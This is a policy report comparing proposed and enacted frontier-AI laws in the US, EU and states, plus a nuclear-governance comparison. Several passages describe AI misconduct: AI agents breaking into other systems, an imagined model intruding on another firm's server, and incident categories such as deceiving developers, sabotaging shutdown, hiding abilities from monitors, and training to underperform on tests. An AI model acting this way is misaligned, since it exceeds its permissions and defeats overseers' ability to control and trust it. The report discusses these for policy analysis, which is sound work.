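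The two bills are the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), both from the U.S. House of Representatives. Anthropic (2026) published its framework in June, and by November it had turned the ideas into a draft federal bill and shared it with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Revenue and spending thresholds can classify the same company differently. A laboratory might train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and spend $2 billion a year on research, but earn only $10 million a year because it has hardly any products. Ball and Ramakrishnan's law and Anthropic's framework would both cover it. Under SB 53 it would have only the lighter duties of a smaller developer. The Kill Switch Act would not cover it, nor would either company tier of the FRONTIER Act, since its revenue over 36 months would be just $30 million. If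 the main worry is harm before release, spending is the better measure because it indicates what a company may be building, whereas revenue indicates how widely the company has sold its AI.

Legislators sometimes choose the figure for political reasons. An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue line at $100 million, and the sponsors raised it to $500 million in response to opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law's definitions by regulation, so changing them now requires a new statute.

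### Tested capability

A test can measure a dangerous ability more directly. The US government chose this approach in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed in early June 2026. The order told several agencies to develop a classified process for assessing how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers take part voluntarily and can ask about models they are still building. A good hacking test would flag a small distilled model with serious hacking skills but not a video generator, however much compute its developer had used.

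The main difficulty is that a developer has to build a model before anyone can test it. By then the company has spent the money, its engineers may already be using the model, and thieves may have had a chance to steal it. Testing during training helps somewhat, but Ball and Ramakrishnan note that abilities are hardest to assess at that stage. A later test can also miss abilities, since users often find better ways to use a model after its release.

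They also warn that if strict duties begin when a developer discovers a dangerous ability, the developer has a reason not to look for one. If developers stopped looking, the loss would be serious, because most of what the public knows about the risks currently comes from them. Government testers have no such motive, but under the 2026 order a company that fears the result can decline to take part.

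The order covers only hacking, so a model that helped people make pathogens could pass. Outsiders also cannot judge the tests. The administration said it had finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose the contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). People familiar with the matter told Politico that the vetting would apply only to top American models and exempt cheaper ones, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*.

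Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer who knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them. But a company also needs to know whether a rule applies to it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls on encryption, where for decades the government published the key lengths at which controls began but kept its assessment methods classified. She suggests a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers would learn from a public compute or capability screen that they face a review, but the tests used in the review would be secret.

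Combining the measurements this way solves part of the timing problem. A developer would know from its planned compute that a test was coming, and the strictest duties would apply only if the test revealed a dangerous ability. The EU's presumption works somewhat like this, since it is based on compute but can be rebutted with evidence of weaker ability. But a distilled model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would fall below a threshold of 10^25. Officials could lower the threshold, which would bring in many more developers. This might be practical if the only immediate duty were a test, since a run against the British test network cost little once the testers had built it.

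### Four hard cases

Four invented cases show how much the choice of test matters:

- **A chatbot on a frontier model.** A company with $20 million in revenue rents a frontier developer's model and offers it to dentists under its own brand.
- **A cheap open-weight model.** A developer with $200 million in revenue and a $300 million research budget trains a general model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, for less than $100 million. The model is some months behind the frontier, and anyone can download it.
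- **A small biology model.** A university laboratory trains a model on protein data with 10^24 FLOP.
- **An internal model.** A leading developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of several hundred million dollars, and uses it only to write its own software.

| Test | Chatbot company | Open-weight model | Biology model | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
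| California SB 53 | No | No | No | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | No | No | No | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | No | No | Doubtful |
| Anthropic's framework | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | No | No | No | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Depends on the test, but reportedly exempt | No | Only if the developer volunteers it |

The results for the chatbot company seem right. The frontier developer is responsible for the model, and consumer law covers what the chatbot tells dentists. The Kill Switch Act, however, also applies to companies operating a system that includes someone else's model, so a chatbot company that earned $500 million from such a system could fall under the bill even if it had never trained a model.

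The rules leave the largest gap for the open-weight model. Only the European test clearly covers it, and Arab 48 reports that an open license does not exempt a developer from the EU's systemic-risk duties. If the developer had reached the same ability through distillation with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the European presumption would not apply either. The gap matters because many attackers already use cheap open models. A developer's size is also a poor guide to how many people run its model once the weights are public. Lowering the line would not fully solve this, because the developer could not recall the copies.

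None of the tests covers the biology model. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none. SB 53 would exclude a narrow model even if its developer used a hundred times as much compute. That exclusion is partly deliberate, because narrower laws can regulate specialized models. But a university that read only the frontier laws could wrongly conclude that its model was harmless.

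The tests differ most on models that developers keep for internal use. SB 53 applies once a developer begins training a frontier model, and its definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing and using the model as well as releasing it. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has said that Europe's rules cover a model's whole life cycle. But the AI Act's timetable depends on when a developer puts a model on the market, so it is uncertain whether the act applies to a model that never reaches the market.

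The Kill Switch Act defines a covered company by a system it offers to others. A leading developer would qualify through its public products, but it is debatable whether its duties would extend to a model it kept to itself. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore asks whether it would cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

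### A rising line or a fixed level of danger

France and Germany have pushed to raise the EU's threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising it. The Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it had not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

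Two trends make it hard to choose a new compute threshold. The compute behind frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the law is meant for the leading developers. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Suppose an ability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold each year. After two years, a developer could reach it with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP and rose with the frontier would then be 2.5 × 10^27, more than 200 times too high to cover the new model.

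The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but never lower them, even though it tells them to consider advances in algorithms. The Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold could come to represent more computing without anyone deciding to raise it, because the same sum buys more as cloud prices fall. The bill does not clearly specify which date's prices apply, so a model covered at first might later fall below the threshold. SB 1047 avoided this by using prices at the start of training, according to the California Assembly. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may eventually need less compute, and suggests that a capability threshold may then make sense.

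Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI, the federal testing body, define frontier AI by its dangerous capabilities and update the definition regularly to keep the category small. This would fix many of the faults of using compute as the criterion, but a small category will not always include every dangerous model. If 50 models can help someone make a pathogen, a definition limited to the five best will leave out 45 of them.

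Whether a rising or a fixed line is better depends on what a rule is for. A rising line suits duties to discover what new models can do, because people understand least about the first model to reach a new level. By the time 50 models have the ability, further reports on it may add little. A fixed line suits duties to keep a known ability from criminals, who can do as much harm with the fiftieth model as with the first. A fixed line might still need to move as defenses improve, since a model that finds only flaws that software makers have already repaired is no longer much of a threat.

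A legislature could require testing and disclosure for the newest models and basic safeguards for every model above a set level of ability. The safeguards would eventually apply to small companies and people who run downloaded models at home. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and left them to future laws. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for such models either. Strict controls on who may possess or use them could threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close cooperation between countries.

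## What governments can require of frontier developers, from disclosure to a ban

By December 2026, three American states and the European Union had laws requiring frontier developers to disclose information and manage risks. The US federal government had only voluntary arrangements, but members of Congress had proposed bills that would let officials review, stop or entirely ban models.

A hypothetical case shows how these measures differ. A large American developer trains a general-purpose model that is above every threshold. On day 0, tests show that the model can break into well-defended company networks. The developer plans to release it to selected partners on day 30 and to the public on day 40. On day 10, a copy of the model doing routine engineering work inside the company breaks into another firm's server. The developer notices the same day, and nobody is hurt.

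| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who decides | On what evidence | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Law | The developer; the state enforces its duties | Published plans and incident reports, plus audits in Illinois | Release the model and contest any penalty |
| EU duties for systemic risk | Law | European Commission | Documents and its own evaluations | Offer fixes, or go to the EU's courts |
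| Executive Order 14409 | Order, voluntary for developers | The developer, after the NSA's tests | Classified hacking tests | Decline to take part |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitment | The developer | Internal and external audits | Disregard it without a set penalty |
| American AI Security Act | Proposal | NSA | Tests lasting 30 to 60 days | Follow the recommendations, or release if the government is late |
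| Anthropic's draft bill | Proposal | A federal judge | Risk of a near-term catastrophe | Oppose the request in court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal | Homeland Security | An incident that has already happened | Petition within 48 hours, then go to court |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Proposal | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent risk of a catastrophe | Ask for a hearing, then go to court |
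| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposal | Congress, then a new agency | None about the particular model during the pause | Wait for the agency's rules |

### Disclosure, incident reports and safety plans

The three state laws rest on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a company's written plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a June 2026 federal draft largely mirrored the duties in the state laws. The draft would require large developers to publish a plan explaining which abilities they consider dangerous, how they protect model weights, and how they decide whether to release a model or use it internally.

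In California, the imagined developer would already have published a plan. By day 40 it would also have to publish a report on the new model, including a summary of its risk assessment. The state could not stop the release. If the developer broke its own plan or made false statements about the risk, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The state might never learn of the break-in on day 10. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws define a critical safety incident mostly by actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. They also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. A harmless break-in would probably count only if the model had hidden what it was doing. If it did count, the developer would have to report it by day 13 under New York's 72-hour deadline and by day 25 under California's 15-day deadline.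 The gap in coverage of harmless break-ins is serious because the real break-ins of 2026 did little damage and were valuable mainly as warnings.

The EU imposes broader duties. Under the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The imagined developer would be subject to these rules once it put the model on the European market on day 40. On day 10, it would be unclear how far the act applied, as with other models in internal use.

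Evidence on compliance covers only a short period, because California's duties began in January 2026 and the Commission gained its power to fine these providers only in August. The Commission's autumn review shows that it has begun to check safety measures, but a company's answers are weak evidence of what its engineers do.

A more basic objection to disclosure laws is that they hold a company mainly to promises it wrote itself. If a developer's plan permits release once safeguards block 95 percent of malicious requests, a state can punish the company for releasing at 90 percent, but the law does not establish that 95 percent is safe. AEI considers compulsory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to keep the figure out of a statute, but somebody still has to judge whether the company's figure is sensible.

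### Who checks the plan

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). ML Strategies describes the Illinois law, S.B. 315, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House, would separate two reviews that people often lump together as "audits". An auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its own plan. For the very largest developers, a second organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, would judge whether the plan and safeguards were good enough. That organization would report at least every six months and could see unredacted records. Officials would also set minimum requirements for the plans.

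Under the bill, a model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the hacking model would bring $50 billion in benefits and had a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss would be $10 billion, so the model might pass. An economist could defend this result, but the developer and its customers would receive most of the benefits, while strangers might suffer the loss.

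The developer would also choose its assessor. An assessor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, and the bill would protect it from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. But the assessor would have to show that it was independent of the industry, and Commerce could revoke its license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. This arrangement depends on having several competent assessors, so the bill would have Congress's auditors report on the market every year.

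### Voluntary early access

Executive Order 14409 would let government experts examine a model instead of relying on the developer's account. Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve a medicine before a company can sell it (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April had alarmed the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and outgoing Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street executives to an urgent meeting about the model (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

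President Trump planned to sign a draft of the order on May 21, but he canceled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and his former AI adviser David Sacks reportedly lobbied against it. He said he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. The May draft offered the government up to 90 days with a model, and the version he signed on June 2 offers up to 30. Both rule out compulsory licensing.

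Under the White House order, the imagined developer could ask the government on day 0 whether its model was covered. If it was, the developer could give officials access until day 30, when its chosen partners would receive the model. The order also lets the government help choose those partners and sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws, so banks and hospitals might be better protected by day 40. But if the NSA thought the model too dangerous to release, the order would give it no power to delay the release. The order also does not require the developer to report the day-10 break-in.

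Critics disagree over whether the scheme is too weak or too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders called it voluntary and almost useless. The libertarian analyst Adam Thierer wrote of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and expects officials to use such open-ended orders to extend their control. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic. Both criticisms can be right, because a company that depends on federal contracts may not feel free to refuse, while the public still has no guarantee that anyone has examined a dangerous model.

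### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, after several companies disclosed break-ins by their AI agents, Trump and six technology executives signed a two-page accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the executives, who came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The signatories agreed that frontier developers should monitor models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The controls should also keep models from entering other systems in unintended ways.

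Under the accord, the imagined developer's own monitors should detect the break-in on day 10, and the board committee should make sure somebody fixes the cause. The accord gives the government no power to act if either fails. It has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the enterprise, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). He told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

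Rivals have a reason to expose one another's failures, but they also share an interest in avoiding regulation, and a company that reports a competitor invites scrutiny of itself. Outside evaluators working within a company could do more to expose its failures. Earlier that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that frontier developers give such evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and Anthropic planned to offer them desks, badges and laptops. Sam Altman quickly made a similar commitment for OpenAI, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

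People who fear that voluntary schemes become compulsory can cite the accord, which says it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. Supporters of regulation would see this as an advantage, since companies can learn which procedures work before Congress requires them. But a company that expects the steps to become law has a reason to promise as little as possible.

### Compulsory review before release

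The American AI Security Act would make early access mandatory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on November 10, 2026, according to MeriTalk. Like the June order, it relies on the NSA and a 30-day period, but developers could not decline. They would have to hand over the model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

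If the imagined developer submitted its model on day 0, the review would end on day 30, or on day 60 if the NSA took its single extension. The extension could delay the release planned for day 40 by 20 days. Any changes the NSA recommended could delay it further, because the developer would generally have to make them before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The review concerns release and deployment, so it might not prevent the break-in on day 10, when the model was running only inside the company.

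The government may not have enough experts for these reviews. Gottheimer says outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The federal testing center, CAISI, has no formal authorization from Congress, although the June draft would have provided it, along with $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Britain's institute needed five months to build its latest hacking test, so reviewers with 30 days would have to use tests they had already prepared.

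The rule on missed deadlines makes the staffing problem more important, because an NSA with too few experts might let dangerous models through when it runs out of time. If Congress removed the rule, the same shortage could keep harmless models off the market indefinitely. Congress could avoid much of this dilemma by paying for the staff first.

A review might also help foreign competitors. An ability that doubles every four months grows by about 40 percent in 60 days, so a delay that long matters in a close race. But the review would delay sales rather than research. The developer could still use the model internally and train its successor, which limits the harm to American progress but does not reduce the risks of internal use. Gottheimer argues that his bill is a way to "win the race the right way". That seems plausible if a well-prepared agency finishes its review in a month, and less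 so if customers come to expect repeated delays.

### Powers to stop a model

Review before release cannot deal with a danger that appears later, so several proposals would let the government halt a model already in use. They differ most in what must happen before a halt and in whether a judge is involved before or after it.

Anthropic's draft bill would grant the narrowest power. An outside evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model but could not halt it on its own. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts notes that no incident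 the leading laboratories have disclosed caused harm on this scale.

The threshold concerns future harm, so the small break-in on day 10 would not itself have to cause $1 billion in damage. Together with the test results from day 0, it might persuade a judge that a much larger attack was near. The developer would reply that entering one poorly protected server does not prove that. Review by a judge protects a company against an official who wants to punish it, but a model can do a great deal of damage while lawyers prepare their arguments.

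The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security act without a judge, but only after an incident. Under the U.S. House text, incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding an ability from a monitor, or pursuing a goal nobody intended. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Companies would have to keep the technical means to stop a model, cut off users or suspend particular accounts.

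The break-in could qualify because it happened during ordinary work and not in a test. If the bill also covers internal models, which is doubtful, the report would be due on day 25. If the department ordered a shutdown on day 26, the developer would have until day 28 to ask the department to reconsider, but the model would stay off in the meantime. The department would have five days to answer, and not answering would count as a refusal. The developer could petition a federal appeals court until day 86. Defying the order could cost the developer $20 million a day.

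The department could not have issued this order on day 0, no matter how alarming the test results were. It would also have to consider what depends on the model. If hospitals used it to monitor their networks, a sudden shutdown might expose them to the attacks officials were trying to prevent. The bill therefore encourages smaller steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version.

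The FRONTIER Act would give officials more power, letting them act before an incident and restrict a model's development or internal use as well as its release. Its definition of a critical safety incident, unlike those in the state laws, covers loss of control even if nobody is hurt. If the break-in counted as loss of control, the developer would have to report it by day 13.

The Secretary of Commerce could then issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with damage thresholds much like those in Anthropic's draft. The developer would normally get a chance to respond first, unless the danger was too urgent. For an order served on day 15, the rest of the procedure could run as follows:

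- **Day 25:** The developer's last day to ask for an expedited hearing.
- **Day 55:** The Secretary's deadline for a decision, if the developer asked on day 25.
- **Day 60:** The provisional order expires unless a final one has replaced it.
- **Day 145:** A final order issued on day 55 expires unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it.

The government would have to justify its order at the hearing. A developer could also ask the Secretary at any time to lift the order, and would get an answer within 14 days. No court could review the provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. A company could therefore lose up to 45 days without an ordinary court examining the evidence. A mistaken order would be expensive because customers might move to a rival, but waiting for a judge's approval could be worse if the danger was real. An order would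 also cover models trained substantially on the halted model's outputs, so the developer could not avoid it through distillation.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill in September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would require frontier developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block an unsafe release, subject to a challenge in federal court. The senators had not yet published a text or decided who would test the models.

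### Do the largest firms write rules for themselves?

Anthropic would be subject to its own draft bill, so it could be accused of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Critics usually worry that large companies welcome expensive rules because small rivals cannot afford them. That worry is weak here because the frontier bills exempt most small companies and place the heaviest duties on the largest ones. It could become stronger if a growing company had to pay for auditors, lawyers and evaluators as soon as it crossed a threshold.

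A company can also benefit from rules that restrain the government. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would be the only federal agency that could suspend a model, and it would need a judge's approval. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such protection because of its dispute with the Pentagon. The FRONTIER Act would likewise make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. Both bills would also replace some state laws, which developers might find harder to influence.

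This is a reason for legislators to check a company's proposals against independent advice, especially on the high damage threshold and the choice of evaluators, where the company's interest and the public's are most likely to differ. The provisions may still be sound. A limit on arbitrary government action protects every developer, and frontier companies know more than legislators about how their models fail. The slowdown Amodei calls for would presumably also cost his own company money.

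### Prohibition until an agency exists

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office, describes a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules and a review process. The agency would then monitor frontier models and oversee the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

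If the law took effect on day 0, the releases planned for days 30 and 40 would not happen. The developer would have to wait until the agency was working, which could mean a pause of 18 months if the agency took that long to set up. The break-in on day 10 would be less likely because the company could not continue advanced development, although it is unclear from the summary whether engineers could keep using a finished model internally.

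The scope of the permanent ban depends on its definition of superintelligence. The sponsors' summary includes systems that match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. It also includes systems able to plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the criteria differently, mentioning the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorization and keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down.

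These differences could decide whether existing products are legal. Sanders announced the bill on September 3, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president thought Astra might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A definition that includes human-level performance might cover it. If unauthorized access alone were enough, the imagined hacking model would also be illegal.

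Supporters can argue that a pause is the only one of these measures that does not require officials to recognize a dangerous model in time. If developers admit they may lose control of their systems, it seems reckless to continue while Congress builds an agency. However, an American pause would give foreign developers more time to catch up than any of the other proposals. The sponsors want international agreements and export controls to prevent this, but those would have to work before foreign developers caught up. A pause would delay useful models along with dangerous ones.

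### Federal law and the states

Most of the federal proposals would preempt, or override, some state laws. Companies want preemption because one incident could otherwise require several reports with different deadlines. States object because Congress might replace their rules with weaker ones and then fail to enforce or update them.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 against an earlier attempt at preemption in July 2025, and supporters later failed to attach another to a defense bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have blocked state laws specifically on AI development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought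 its preemption was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good.

Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI and apply their general laws.

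For the imagined model, this exchange would not obviously weaken protection. The federal bill would let Commerce stop the model and would require a report of the harmless break-in, which state law might not require. State attorneys general who opted in could sue to enforce the bill's reporting and audit duties. Protection would weaken later if states discovered a new problem in one of the three areas and could not act on it.

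Much therefore depends on whether federal law is a ceiling, which forbids stricter state rules, or a floor, which allows them. Suppose Congress sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and Illinois wants 24 hours. A ceiling would block the Illinois rule, while a floor would allow it and block only deadlines longer than 72 hours. A floor lets states experiment but gives companies much less of the uniformity they want. On November 19 Trahan outlined a revised bill with a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast.

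### Congress after the November 2026 elections

None of these federal bills had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act was pending in committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), as were the Kill Switch Act and the American AI Security Act. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3 will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They can set the agenda and demand documents from companies, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Trump could also veto a bill, and on the day of the accord he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord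 to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so if every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Lawler, a Republican, sponsors the review bill. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsors the Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu, a Democrat who will join the House leadership in January. Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the session ends. The FRONTIER Act's future is less clear. Trahan's revision would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him.

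Democrats also disagree over who should handle AI. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special AI committee, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments.

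## The comparison with nuclear weapons: materials, inspection and treaties

No American law can make a Chinese developer submit a model for review. People who want rules that cross borders often point to nuclear weapons, which rival governments have partly controlled through treaties and inspections. Among AI industry leaders, Elon Musk has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has described the most powerful models as nuclear material that could become weapons. Nuclear policy analysts Christopher LaRoche and Ankit Panda discussed these remarks in a September 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, which Digi24 summarizes in *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*. They think the comparison makes nuclear control look more successful than it was and hides what makes AI hard to govern.

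"AI is like nuclear technology" can mean at least five things:

1. AI could be as destructive as nuclear weapons.
2. Governments can control its ingredients, as they control uranium and plutonium.
3. Governments can license its developers, as they license power plants.
4. A state should build the most powerful AI itself, as the United States built the bomb.
5. Treaties and inspectors can contain it.

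A country can decide on licensing or state ownership by itself, but a treaty needs other governments to agree. They are unlikely to admit inspectors unless they fear the technology and the inspectors have something to measure. The prospects for a treaty therefore depend on how destructive AI is and whether anyone can control the inputs needed to build it.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of the technology, international security, treaties and agencies, and domestic safety rules. Hatz found that much of this work does not depend on a close likeness between the two technologies, though critics often dismiss it because they are so different. Strategists borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe how AI differs. Historians look for mistakes to avoid. The radical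 plans of the 1940s also make it easier to discuss equally radical ones today. If an inspection method works for plutonium but not for software, it is useful to know why. The main weakness of this research is that nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can tell how other policies would have turned out.

### How destructive AI might be

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from CISAC at Stanford University, says that equating AI with the sudden and extreme effects of a nuclear launch is misleadingly simple. Its title suggests that nuclear winter, the long cold that might follow a nuclear war, is a closer match.

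Physicists can calculate roughly what a nuclear bomb will do to a city, but the damage from an AI model is harder to predict because it depends much more on who uses the model and how well the victims have prepared. According to *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in War on the Rocks, the harm from advanced AI comes when people use a released model for malicious ends, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. This describes misuse well but doesn't account for the break-ins that happened during developers' own tests.

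In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, an article for the British institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) pointed out that the nuclear danger was known and measurable from early on. They cited calculations that fewer than 100 weapons could destroy the conditions for human life, and saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. The evidence on hacking is much stronger now than in 2023, but no one has shown that AI is as destructive as nuclear weapons. An international treaty may not require that level of danger, since inspectors also enforce a ban on chemical weapons, which have never threatened humanity's survival.

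A more important difference for a treaty is that even a crude, old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is more like engines or electricity, whose value rises gradually with performance. A treaty can ban a country from having a bomb, but a treaty on AI would have to specify how much ability is too much, which is as hard internationally as it is in domestic law. The article concedes that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but considers the idea ambiguous and unproven.

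### How nuclear control works

Knowledge of how to build a bomb spread quickly after 1945, as Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* notes. The material is much harder to get. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power plants need 3 to 5 percent, and weapons usually need about 90 percent. Enrichment, which raises this share, takes a large amount of raw material. If the waste still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, the natural uranium needed for each kilogram of weapons-grade product is:

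(90 − 0.3) ÷ (0.71 − 0.3) ≈ 219 kilograms

Making enough enriched uranium for one bomb takes about six tonnes of natural uranium, usually processed in thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. The alternative is plutonium, which forms in reactors. A country must then separate it from used fuel in a heavily shielded chemical plant. Both routes need conspicuous facilities and leave chemical traces, and Afina and Lewis point out that inspectors can detect very small traces.

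The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. It measures this material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, a little more than the Nagasaki bomb contained because it allows for losses in manufacturing. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

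Inspectors compare the amount of material a plant should have with the amount they measure. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 10. It should have 110 kilograms left, so if inspectors measure only 102, 8 kilograms are missing, which is one significant quantity. But at a plant that handles 800 kilograms a year and measures to within 1 percent, measurement error alone could account for an 8-kilogram gap. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, cameras and surprise visits. If they conclude that a country has broken the rules, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which decides on any punishment.

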